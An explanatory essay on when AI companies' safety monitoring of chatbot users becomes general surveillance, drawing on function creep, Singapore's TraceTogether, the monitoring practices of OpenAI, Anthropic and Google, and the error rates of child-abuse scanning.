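# When safety monitoring of AI users becomes surveillance

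## What separates safety monitoring from surveillance?

Safety monitoring is automated or human checking of how people use a service, in order to prevent a stated harm. Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, look for adults grooming children, people planning violence, fraud, requests for help with weapons, and teenagers on products meant for adults. Software does most of the checking. Companies run conversations through a classifier, a model that scores how likely text, images or behaviour are to belong to some category. A high score flags the message or account so that a program or an employee can act on it.

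General surveillance is the ability to watch people who are not under suspicion, keep records linked to them, and use those records for new purposes. An organisation can have this ability for years without using it. Safety monitoring tends to provide most of what this ability requires. To find the one user in many thousands who is planning an attack, a company has to look at what the others write too, and it usually keeps some of what it finds.

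### Why one log can serve both

A row in a chatbot company's safety log might hold an account name, a time, the text of a conversation, a score for self-harm and a reviewer's note. The company keeps it to check whether the conversation was flagged correctly and to notice if the same person is in danger again. Nothing in the row limits it to that use. An advertiser, an immigration officer or the other side in a custody case could learn what they wanted to know from the same row, just by querying the database differently.

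*The irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep* (Carrigan, 2015) quotes a passage from Mark Andrejevic's book *Infoglut* on how little separates marketing from counter-terrorism for a statistician, because the tools that predict which customers will change phone company are also used to look for terrorists. *Dataveillance, Design, and the Demise of Interpretive Flexibility* (Aho, 2025) describes how designers now collect usage data remotely and keep adjusting a product after its release. With most chatbots, the conversation takes place on the company's computers, so the company already has the text before it decides what to look for.

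Detection is just as easy to redirect. A classifier that scores messages for threats can score them for something else once someone gives it a new category. Hash matching compares a short fingerprint of a file with a list of fingerprints of known files, so whoever edits the list decides which files it detects.

### Function creep

This kind of redirection is usually called function creep, or mission creep. Most writers use the term loosely, for any gradual widening of a technology's use beyond its original purpose, which makes it hard to see what is wrong with function creep. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom (2017) pointed out that much innovation and art would qualify, since hackers and artists constantly use tools in ways nobody planned.

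The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops found that hundreds of publications a year used the term "function creep" but none had analysed it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data. "Proper activity" means what the system is supposed to do, which is narrower than what it is technically able to do. A change is "transformative" if it in effect produces a different kind of system, and "imperceptibly" so if people do not recognise this when it happens. "Contestable" follows from the other terms, because people had no chance to argue about a change of kind they did not recognise.

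For Koops, this also distinguishes function creep from innovation. An innovation may transform a system just as much, but people recognize it as new and can debate it. Function creep is worrying partly because of the new use and partly because that debate doesn't happen.

On Koops's account, the change goes unnoticed because it looks linear but is not. Suppose a chatbot company scans for threats to shoot up a school. It adds threats against any person, which seems sensible, then threats to property, and then plans to block a road or occupy a building. Each step adds one category to an existing list and looks no bigger than the one before, but by the end a system for saving lives has become a system for spotting protesters. Koops connects this pattern with ratchet effects, where each step is easier to take than to reverse, and with "reverse adaptation", where people fit their aims to the tools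 they already have.

Koops proposes that those in charge of a system regularly assess what it does. Where its function has changed, they should either argue openly that the change fits the system's purpose or make the change more acceptable. Arif Kornweitz, a researcher at the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design, thinks this treats such change as the exception when it is the rule. In an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz argues that algorithmic systems are built for reuse, and that the "purpose" they stray from is whatever the people in power have declared it to be. This is hard to dispute as a description of AI models, since a general-purpose model has no single function to outgrow. The argument weakens Koops's remedy, at least where the company that wants the new use also judges whether it fits. It is less of a problem for Koops's definition, because a company can still announce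 what its monitoring is for and people can still hold it to the announcement.

Another gap in the concept of function creep matters more for safety systems. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a paper on AI in American welfare offices, argues that the concept describes systems that begin to do more, but misses those that keep their official purpose and drift in a particular direction within it. For example, a chatbot company might at first respond to messages about suicide with a helpline number, and later by calling the police. The purpose is still to prevent suicide, but the response now affects the user very differently.

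### Six kinds of expansion

Tracking only a monitoring system's purpose is therefore not enough, because the system can expand in at least six ways, and it can expand in one without expanding in the others.

| What grows | An example from a chatbot service |
|---|---|
| Purpose | A filter for questions about bomb-making starts to look for leaked company documents. |
| People covered | Checks that applied only to accounts with past violations now run on every account. |
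| Data collected | The system reads photographs and location as well as typed text. |
| Recipients | Flags that only the company's reviewers saw now go to a government agency. |
| Length of storage | Flagged chats that used to disappear after a month stay on file for years. |
| Consequences | A flag that used to trigger a warning now closes the account. |

Some of this growth will be justified. For example, a company that learns of a new kind of fraud ought to look for it. The scheme only helps people see where a system has changed, which function creep hides.

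### TraceTogether

Singapore's COVID-19 contact-tracing system, TraceTogether, grew in all six ways without using AI. It began in March 2020 as a phone app. Phones that came near each other exchanged Bluetooth signals, and each kept an encrypted record of the others for 25 days. If the owner tested positive, the record went to the health ministry, whose staff used it to find people who might need to quarantine.

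Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of Singapore's TraceTogether programme, told Parliament on 5 June 2020 that its data was "only used for contact tracing" (*TraceTogether Programme*). *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a November 2020 survey in which 68 percent of Singaporeans had high or very high confidence that the government would keep the data to that use. *The ethics and value of contact tracing apps*, a paper written for Scotland's pandemic response, had already recorded frequent fears elsewhere that governments would use such data for policing.

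On 4 January 2021, a member of Parliament asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data. Desmond Tan, the minister of state for home affairs, answered that the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) let them obtain any data for a criminal investigation, including this data (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The next day, Balakrishnan said, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier" (Balakrishnan, 2021, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*). The police had already asked for the data once, over a murder in May 2020. Tan said that the suspect's phone did not have the app and the request produced nothing useful (Tan, 2021, winding-up speech on the *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*).

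Compared with what Koops's definition describes, strikingly little had to happen for the police to gain access to the data. Nobody rewrote the app to allow it. The police's power was older than the app and covered the data as soon as it existed. Nor did anyone need to act in bad faith. Pritam Singh, the leader of the opposition, relayed some Singaporeans' view that the government had been careless, not dishonest or malicious. Sylvia Lim (2021), an opposition colleague speaking on the same bill, asked the harder question of why nobody in the government had corrected the assurance in all those months.

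Within a week of the disclosure, Singapore's Smart Nation and Digital Government Office, in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), acknowledged the error and promised a law, which passed on 2 February. The Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) lets public agencies use the data only for contact tracing, except when police are investigating seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, killing, kidnapping and rape. It overrides any other statute, and a person may refuse an order that falls outside the exception. An official who misuses the data faces a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, two years in prison, or both. Only Parliament, not ministers, can amend the list of offences.

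The law let police use the data in seven kinds of investigation. That was more access than the promise of June 2020 allowed, but far less than the Criminal Procedure Code had given them, since the Code covered every kind of investigation. The government and its critics could therefore each accurately describe the law as narrowing or widening police access, whichever suited them.

The six kinds of expansion give a fuller account:

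- The purpose grew from tracing infections to investigating crime.
- The people covered grew from volunteers to migrant workers, for whom CSIS dates compulsory use to May 2020, and then to anyone who wanted to enter certain public places.
- The data grew when the app began to register national identity numbers along with phone numbers, a change that Balakrishnan announced in the same speech as the promise.
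- The recipients grew from a small group of health officials to the police.
- Storage grew from 25 days to forever in one case. When the government closed the system, as its statement *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) records, it deleted the contact-tracing data but let the police keep the data from the 2020 murder indefinitely, in case of a later legal challenge. What that data consists of is unclear, given Tan's statement that the request had yielded nothing useful.
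- The consequences grew from quarantine to possible prosecution.

Only the police access caused an outcry. The identity numbers and the compulsory use had arrived earlier, each with a public-health reason attached.

### Two positions on what counts as surveillance

On one view, scanning everyone is surveillance from the first day, whatever the purpose. Users cannot see the purpose. They know only that something reads what they write, and they may stop asking about an illness, an abortion or a political group because of it. This is a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech or enquiry because they believe someone is watching, and it can happen without any misuse. Kornweitz gives an example from Syria, where Red Crescent workers feared retribution from the Assad government after the World Food Programme, which keeps biometric records of people receiving aid, announced a partnership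 with the American data firm Palantir. The programme said Palantir had no access to those records, but the possibility was enough to frighten the workers. People who hold this view also see TraceTogether as a warning about promises, since the minister apparently meant his and it failed anyway. They conclude that people should object before anyone builds the system.

The opposing view is that purpose, limits and oversight determine whether monitoring is surveillance. Spam filters, airport scanners and banks' fraud checks all examine everyone, and a word that covers both them and a secret police archive is not useful. Balakrishnan took this position in his January 2021 speech. He said that phone and bank records are also sensitive and open to the police, and that people are protected because the police use this power with restraint and under safeguards. European data protection law rests on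 a related idea, purpose limitation, which forbids organisations to use data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which they collected it. The benefits of monitoring also matter. The Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) put the average time for tracing contacts at under a day and a half, down from four days, with TraceTogether and the other digital tools in use. Some of the limits also held. When several members asked during the debate to add offences to the list, including molestation and crimes against vulnerable people, Tan refused.

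Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust an untested limit. TraceTogether suggests that this depends on who can lift the limit. A minister's assurance did not bind the police, but a statute with criminal penalties, which the government could not change without going back to Parliament, seems to have done so. People who consider all scanning surveillance are right that the ability to scan matters before anyone abuses it, but they put a filter that doesn't store messages in the same category as a permanent archive. People who think the limits determine whether monitoring is surveillance put too much trust in limits that operators set for themselves and can drop when they like.

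### A working test

A usable test takes something from both positions. A monitoring system amounts to general surveillance, however good the reason for building it, if it meets three conditions: the operator can point it at new targets without building anything new or getting outside approval, it covers people under no suspicion, and it leaves records that someone could use against them. Outside approval means approval from a court, a legislature or a regulator with the power to refuse, not from the company's own policy team.

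For TraceTogether in 2020, the answer to all three questions was yes. The law of February 2021 partly changed the answer about new targets. It required an act of Parliament to add an eighth category of crime, but each request within the existing seven needed approval only from the police's own Criminal Investigation Department. Lim had asked who would decide whether a crime fell inside a category, and said the investigator should not decide alone. The answer about records changed in 2024, when nearly everyone's were deleted.

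The test also separates chatbot services that look identical from the outside. Two services might both score every message from every user and refuse to answer when the score is high, but one discards the score and the other saves it under the user's name. Either company could add a new category at any time. Only the company that saves the scores has a general surveillance system, though the other would have one if it started saving them too.

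## How does an AI company monitor its users?

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), an August post mostly about users in emotional distress, disclosed that people at the company read some of what users type into ChatGPT. When OpenAI detects someone planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small team of trained reviewers, who can ban the account. If they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI may refer the case to the police. OpenAI said it was not then referring cases of self-harm, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

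OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process more fully. To see how it works, suppose a warehouse worker called Owen, whose manager has just cut his shifts, writes to ChatGPT on a Thursday night: "He'll be sorry on Monday. How do I find out what time he gets in?" Owen may be planning to assault his manager or to hand him a formal grievance before the shift starts.

### Scoring the message

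Software scans messages before any person reads them. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering), hash matching and blocklists. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude. According to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), each checks for a particular kind of violation, and several can run at once while the conversation continues.

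The companies check the reply as well. OpenAI automatically blocks replies that its classifiers flag as going against the model's safety training. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a milder step for businesses that build on its models, which is to delay a reply while the system runs more checks. Anthropic can also add instructions to Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives along with the user's message. The user then gets a more cautious answer, possibly with no sign that a classifier was involved.

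This monitoring leaves a small record. OpenAI tells developers who use its API, the interface that connects other companies' software to its models, what the record contains. These "abuse monitoring logs" may include prompts, responses and classifier outputs, and OpenAI creates them by default for all API use, suspicious or not. Its posts about ChatGPT do not list what the equivalent log contains. At this stage, mainly programs read the record. The company can use it to improve its classifiers or, as with any such log, search it later for another purpose.

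### Scoring the account

A score for a single angry sentence is weak evidence, so companies count violations over time. Anthropic's older statement *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes tracking violations by user and customer, with automatic action or a review once they reach a threshold. OpenAI is unusually specific about how it monitors business customers. It sorts their requests by risk, and a customer whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels gets an error and a warning email. If the high-risk requests continue past a time limit, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the customer's access to the model.

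That customer might be an app with a million users, only one of whom is dangerous. OpenAI recommends that developers send a "safety identifier", a stable code for each person using their app, so that it can block one person without blocking the others. It advises them to make the code by hashing an email address or internal user ID, which turns it into a string of characters that doesn't show the original. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* also suggests assigning IDs to users. Both companies let developers decide whether to send them.

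Hashing a user's email address hides their name from OpenAI but still gives them a pseudonym. The same address always produces the same code, so one person's requests can be linked into a history, and the developer can look up who that person is. Somebody using a homework app could acquire a safety record at OpenAI without ever opening an OpenAI account. That record could be hard to get rid of, since OpenAI says it currently has no way to unblock an identifier.

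OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, says that OpenAI trained the model so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users "flagged as potentially high risk". Such a flag has to outlast the message that caused it, so ChatGPT appears to save at least some of its monitoring results to the user's account.

### Why companies look across many chats

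Suppose Owen had asked in a separate chat on Tuesday whether employers must tell staff where the security cameras are. A week before that, he had asked how to stop lying awake angry. Both questions are ordinary, but read alongside Thursday's message, they could suggest that he was planning an attack or preparing for an employment tribunal.

OpenAI argues for combining them because a message can seem harmless when the pattern around it is not. ChatGPT now carries short safety summaries from one chat to another. In its own tests, OpenAI found that the share of safe responses improved by 52 percent in cases involving harm to others. Over more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Both scores are high, but a mistake in a summary can carry over into a chat that doesn't include Owen's original words.

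Anthropic uses a related method, hierarchical summarisation, to watch for harmful hacking and for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. Software summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together for signs of trouble across an account. This can catch, for example, an automated propaganda campaign in which no single post breaks a rule.

The case for looking at patterns of use is strongest when the harm takes a long time to prepare. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, describes how OpenAI worked with experts to map how someone might misuse its models to make a biological weapon. They concluded that it would take weeks or months of sustained use. A company that judged each question separately would have to refuse many ordinary biology questions or miss the dangerous project. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*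 makes the same argument about state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, which the company's classifiers can detect only across many requests.

Sometimes monitoring protects the account holder. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions thieves who steal a business's login details and use its account. Each of their requests may look normal, but the way the account is used changes. To notice the change, Anthropic needs to know how the account is usually used.

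Enforcing bans is another reason to link activity to a person. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. To do this, it must keep some information about the person after the ban and compare it with other accounts, most of which belong to people who have broken no rules. Anthropic also blocks fraudulent sign-ups. Neither company says which details it compares.

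Anthropic's investigators also use sources other than the chats. They compare an account's activity with typical use, check it against outside reports of threats, and watch social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums.

The record began as a sentence with a score and is now an account of what a user has been asking about for weeks. Summaries reduce some of the intrusion, because fewer people need to read the full text, but they also make the record more useful to anyone else who obtains it. For example, a lawyer in a custody dispute would much rather have a one-page summary of a parent's state of mind than four thousand messages about dinner and homework.

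### Human review

If the system flags Owen's account, a trained reviewer at OpenAI looks at the message, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern over time. OpenAI says it limits reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or refer the case to investigators, who look more closely and assess the risk against structured criteria. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases.

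OpenAI uses human reviewers here because automated systems can detect a signal without identifying what the user meant. Human review is Owen's best protection against a wrong accusation, because a person who finds three questions about tribunal deadlines next to the one about cameras will probably understand what is going on. But finding them requires reading Owen's other chats, including the one about lying awake, and the more the reviewer reads, the fairer and more intrusive the review becomes.

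The review also creates a record of a human judgement about whether this man is dangerous, which an outsider would probably give more weight than a classifier's score. OpenAI's 2026 post does not say whether a dismissed flag is removed from the account or stays there for the next reviewer to see.

Anthropic has published tighter rules for business customers who use its most capable models and whose data it previously deleted immediately. By default, none of its staff can read these customers' stored conversations. If automated systems flag something, a small set of approved reviewers can look, and each time they do, it is recorded in a log they cannot alter. The rules do not cover Claude's consumer plans.

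Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), human reviewers, some of whom work for outside service providers, read a subset of chats to improve the product and enforce its rules. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to these providers, but this protects the user less if the chat names their warehouse and manager. Users can turn off the Keep Activity setting to stop reviewers from reading their future chats for product improvement. They cannot opt out of safety review, because Google still uses those chats, with help from human reviewers, to protect "Google, our users, and the public".

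Google's notice also says that the company does not use Gemini chats to show ads, and adds, "If this changes, we will clearly communicate it to you." This is more candid than a promise that it will never happen, but it commits Google only to telling users about a new purpose, not to asking their permission.

### Warnings, bans and referrals

If the reviewer dismisses Owen's flag, he will probably never learn that anyone reviewed it. Most cases that go further are resolved between the company and the user. Anthropic may warn a user or, in severe cases, close the account. OpenAI revokes access for offences that merit a ban, and users can appeal.

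In a few cases, OpenAI alerts people outside the company. It may notify parents who have linked their account to their teenager's, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a similar alert about serious self-harm risk to someone an adult user has chosen. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. For biological misuse, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* warns of "additional investigation into the user", which could go beyond the chats. OpenAI's confidentiality rules for its own reviewers no longer control who sees the information once a parent or a police officer has it.

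### Identity checks for high-risk capabilities

Some requests stay ambiguous even when a company reads the whole conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code. The request may be worded the same way whether the person wants to fix the vulnerabilities or exploit them. OpenAI responded by letting people who prove their identity and professional purpose get help that the model would refuse to others.

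The scheme began in February 2026 and now operates as Daybreak, which has two tiers. As OpenAI describes them, Daybreak Blue makes some models refuse fewer requests for defensive work, such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red covers advanced security testing, gives access to specialised models and is generally open only to organisations.

To get trusted cyber access from OpenAI, an individual must be an adult on an eligible paid plan and verify their identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that verification includes a government ID check and a know-your-customer check like those banks use. The applicant also needs a physical security key to log in, which protects the account from thieves and makes it harder for the owner to claim later that somebody else typed a request. For organisations, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*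 describes a business check by Persona, an identity-verification company, after which OpenAI assesses eligibility and suitability itself. When an individual fails verification, OpenAI says its support staff cannot overrule the decision or give details of the checks.

Monitoring continues after approval. Some safeguards still apply, and Daybreak does not by default stop OpenAI from storing what its members type. OpenAI may therefore hold a security researcher's verified name and stated line of work together with a log of their most sensitive technical questions. Intelligence services and criminals would find a list of such people valuable.

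There is a good argument for accepting identity checks. Without them, a company has to treat everyone as a possible attacker, and OpenAI admits that its earlier restrictions got in the way of legitimate security work. The checks also make misuse riskier for the user, although OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says they will not prevent all of it. They are optional, since ordinary ChatGPT remains available without them.

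Some AI companies also check users' identities. In April 2025, Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* reported that OpenAI planned an ID check for organisations using its API, with each ID able to verify only one organisation every 90 days. The following month, Anthropic said that it manually vets the users it exempts from certain classifiers. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* now says that users may have to show a government photo ID, and perhaps take a live selfie, for "a few use cases" or as part of "routine platform integrity checks". It does not name the use cases, so users cannot tell in advance what would trigger a request. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic says it uses them only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, and shares them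 only with its fraud-prevention partners unless a valid legal process requires otherwise.

### Who is exempt

The main exemptions are for business customers. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, the AI company processes a customer's prompts and replies without storing them afterwards. Classifiers still scan each exchange as it happens, so these customers are exempt mainly from storage and human reading.

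In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models and began keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days. Banks and other regulated businesses objected. In August OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero retention for its own advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two policies. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that looks for patterns across a customer's stored exchanges and reports only the type and severity of a problem to OpenAI. Anthropic then announced an alternative that lets eligible customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage and have their own staff review the flags. Anthropic credits talks with more than 100 customers for the change, but OpenAI's better terms must also have contributed.

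| Company | What it checks | Who reviews flags | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Content and behaviour in ChatGPT, including patterns across chats; API requests and replies; images, for known or suspected child abuse | Trained staff, with closer investigation of serious cases | Approved API customers, whose content stays out of the logs. OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child abuse, and can withdraw the exemption for particular models after written notice |
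| Anthropic | Prompts and replies in Claude; summaries of an account's activity; images uploaded to its own products, against lists of known child abuse material | Its own staff; for eligible businesses under the new system, the customer's staff | Businesses with zero retention, though on the most capable models only those that qualify |
| Google | Prompts, uploads, shared screens, and data from connected apps and devices | Trained reviewers, some at outside firms | Work and school accounts may have other terms. In April 2025 Google told Workspace customers that nobody reviewed their content |

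Owen uses a personal account at home, so he qualifies for none of these business arrangements. They show that a company can look for patterns across many chats without its own employees reading them, so it is fair to ask why consumers don't get the same protection. One answer is that a bank has compliance staff who can investigate a flag, while a private user who is planning an attack can't be trusted to review his own chats. Somebody has to read Owen's chats to tell whether he is expressing a grievance or making a threat. A bank employee's flagged chats are also read by a person, who under Anthropic's new system may work for the bank.

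The three companies' descriptions of their monitoring omit the score at which they flag a message, the number of reviewers, the share of flags that a person examines, and how often the process ends in action against the wrong user. The companies have a good reason to keep the scores secret, because people would use them to stay just below the threshold. The number of reviewers and the rate of mistaken bans seem unlikely to help anyone do that.

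## How accurate is monitoring, and what does it prevent or deter?

Outsiders cannot check AI companies' individual flags, but they can roughly estimate how such a monitoring system must perform because so few AI users are dangerous.

For a person under suspicion, the number that matters is precision, the share of flags that are correct:

precision = true flags ÷ all flags

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of users who belong to the category sought. Suppose a hypothetical service has 1 billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. Its classifier catches 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. That produces 900 correct flags and about 1 million false ones, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct.

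Human review improves this a lot. If reviewers keep 90 percent of the true flags and only 1 percent of the false ones, 810 planners and about 10,000 people who have planned nothing remain. Only about 7.5 percent of the remaining flags are right, even though this example assumes that both the classifier and the reviewers are very accurate.

The company could truthfully call its classifier 99.9 percent accurate, but that figure is close to worthless here because a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.9999 percent of users.

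### Moving the threshold

If the company lowers its classifier's threshold for raising a flag, it catches more planners but also flags more other users. The table continues the invented example with the same reviewers throughout.

| Threshold | Planners flagged | Others flagged | Planners left after review | Others left after review | Remaining flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 (60%) | 10,000 (0.001%) | 540 | 100 | 84% |
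| Middle | 900 (90%) | 1 million (0.1%) | 810 | 10,000 | 7.5% |
| Low | 990 (99%) | 10 million (1%) | 891 | 100,000 | 0.9% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low finds 81 more planners but leaves about 90,000 more innocent people under suspicion, or roughly 1,100 for each extra planner. It also gives reviewers ten times as much to read, and hurried reviewers would probably make mistakes at a higher rate than the one used in the table. The high threshold puts fewer innocent users under suspicion but misses 460 out of 1,000 planners.

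The best threshold depends on what happens to the people still flagged at the end. Showing a helpline number to 100,000 people who don't need it does little harm, but sending police to the homes of 10,000 innocent people would do a great deal. A reasonable argument for the middle threshold is that 10,000 people are only one in 100,000 users, and 810 is a large number of planned attacks.

The example makes the company look better in one way, because it counts people, whereas classifiers mostly score messages. If each harmless message has a one in 100,000 chance of being falsely flagged, someone who sends 1,000 of them has about a 1 percent chance of at least one false flag, which is the error rate in the bottom row.

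Scanning only a higher-risk group makes a larger share of flags correct. If the company ran the middle-threshold classifier only on a million users with past violations, and 500 of the planners were among them, it would raise 450 true flags and about 1,000 false ones. Nearly a third of the flags would be correct before human review, but the company would not be scanning the other 500 planners. In *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control*, the legal scholar Stephan Dreyer (2026) prefers targeted orders based on concrete suspicion to scanning everyone, because they are easier to justify legally. Targeted orders also produce fewer mistakes per flag.

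### Measured error in scans for child abuse

The best measurements come from email and messaging services that scan for child sexual abuse, because the temporary European law that allowed the scanning also required the services to report on it. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) collects their figures for 2023 and 2024.

Hash matching can be extremely reliable at finding known images. The Commission cites an estimate, based on testing, that Microsoft's PhotoDNA wrongly matches no more than one image in 50 billion. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024, so at that rate it should expect less than one false match. It identified just over 26,000 of those items as abuse material, whereas a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of items would have produced 9.6 million false flags.

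Classifiers are still the only way to find images that nobody has seen before, and so to find some children nobody is looking for yet. Even the official account of their accuracy is confused. The Commission writes that Thorn, a nonprofit that makes detection software, can set its classifier to 99 percent precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". But precision is the share of flagged images that show abuse, while the false positive rate is the share of innocent images that are flagged. Both figures can be true only if at least about 9 percent of all scanned images show abuse, and in Microsoft's traffic the share was 0.00027 percent.

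The companies' own error figures are low, with one exception:

| Company | Error rate in 2023 | Error rate in 2024 | What the company counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Hash matches that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored after an appeal, as a share of all items it acted on |
| Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers | 20% | 13% | Cases flagged as grooming in which moderators took no action |
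| Microsoft | None given | None given | It said it had too little data |

LinkedIn reported 0 percent, which it reached by dividing zero reversals by zero appeals.

These rates are not comparable. Meta's counts only people who appealed and won, so it leaves out anyone who gave up or was too ashamed to try. Google's and Yubo's treat a flag as correct once a reviewer agrees with it, so they don't count flags that reviewers wrongly upheld. Yubo's rate is the most relevant to chatbots because its software judges conversations, where much depends on what people mean. None of the companies reported how much abuse its tools missed, so Yubo could lower its error rate by raising its threshold, and the published figures wouldn't show that more grooming was getting through.

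### Medical photographs

The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes the case of Mark, a San Francisco father who photographed his toddler's swollen genitals in February 2021. The family sent pictures to a doctor at a nurse's request, and Mark's Android phone copied the photographs to Google's servers. Two days later Google disabled his account.

Google's classifier for new abuse images had flagged the photographs. Under Google's usual procedure, a human moderator would then have confirmed the flag. Google reported Mark to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse that passes such reports to police. San Francisco police got warrants for everything in the account, including searches, location history and messages. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred" and tried to tell Mark, but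 could not reach him because Google had shut off his email and phone service. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter that December. He sent the police report to Google, which still refused to restore the account and later told him it would permanently delete the account.

The same thing happened to Cassio, a father in Houston, that weekend. A detective cleared him after seeing his messages with the paediatrician, but Google kept his account closed too. Google stood by both decisions, saying that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photographs and that a search of his account had found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video, but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning.

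Mark's photographs looked like what the classifier was trained to find, and the reporter who saw them called the decision to flag them understandable. The infection, the nurse's request and the doctor's appointment made them innocent, but none of these was in the images, so a reviewer looking at the same images was likely to make the same mistake as the software. The invented example above assumes that review removes 99 percent of false flags, but review works that well only if the reviewer has information the classifier lacks. The police had such information, and they cleared both men.

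The case also shows why a reviewer's confirmation is a poor measure of whether a flag was correct. The method behind Google's rate in the table would have counted Mark's photographs as a correct detection once a reviewer agreed with the flag. Later in 2022, Google's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* claimed an "incredibly low false positive rate" for matching files against confirmed abuse images. That may well be true, but neither father was flagged by matching.

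Two cases are too few to estimate how often people are falsely accused. Google filed more than 600,000 reports in 2021, and the technologist Jon Callas pointed out to The New York Times that people falsely accused of this crime have good reason to keep quiet.

### What police find in the reports

Police figures look much worse than the companies'. Germany's interior ministry, federal criminal police and child-abuse commissioner said in a joint press release that NCMEC sent the police 205,728 reports in 2024 (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). Of these, 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law and the rest, about 48 percent, were not. The journalist Andre Meister (2026) found in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that the police were still receiving more than 500 reports a day and that about half were still not criminally relevant.

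Companies put their error rate at around 1 percent, while the German police discard nearly half of the reports they receive. These figures can both be right, because companies judge images against their own rules and the American legal definition, while the police assess whether someone in Germany has committed a crime. Sweden also told the Commission that some reports describe nothing illegal under Swedish law. The German figure therefore doesn't measure how often the software was wrong. The difference matters little to the person reported, since a police officer may look at their private pictures in either case.

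Passing on reports also introduces errors. In June 2026, Meister reported in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* that the German federal police had accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography. The material was two legal YouTube videos, one of them a 1988 documentary about the film composer Hans Zimmer. The police admitted the error only after Meister asked about it.

### Error rates for chatbots

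OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish nothing comparable to the Commission's table for flags on chatbot conversations. Google's figures cover hash matching, not Gemini conversations. When OpenAI tested its safety summaries, it measured the quality of the summaries and replies, but not how many harmless people the summaries cast suspicion on.

Anthropic comes closest. Its 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* tested filters against requests for help with weapons and found that they raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That increase is a measure of error, but a user whose question is wrongly blocked loses an answer without coming under suspicion. Anthropic also publishes how many accounts it bans, how many users appeal and how many appeals succeed. Like Meta's figure, the appeal numbers leave out everyone who doesn't appeal.

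A company could better measure how often it wrongly flags accounts by having people who did not make the original decisions review a random sample of them with more context. It could then publish the share they overturn. To estimate what it misses, it could also review a random sample of unflagged accounts, but that would mean reading the chats of people it had no reason to suspect. For something as rare as planned violence, that sample would also have to be enormous to contain even one case.

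### Children identified, suspects and convictions

The benefits of scanning are clearest in child abuse cases, because an investigator who finds a child can sometimes stop ongoing abuse. NCMEC told police about more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021. Not all of them were actual victims, since The New York Times found that the count included Mark's and Cassio's sons.

European governments reported 22,473 identified children for 2024, but not all of them were found through scanning. Germany reported 19,344 of them, and its count covers all investigations of child abuse, including some that had nothing to do with the internet. Austria counts only children identified from NCMEC's reports. In 2024 it received 18,276 reports and identified six children. This low ratio understates what scanning achieves, because many reports are about old images that have been circulating for years,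 and removing those images spares the people in them some further humiliation even if police identified them long ago.

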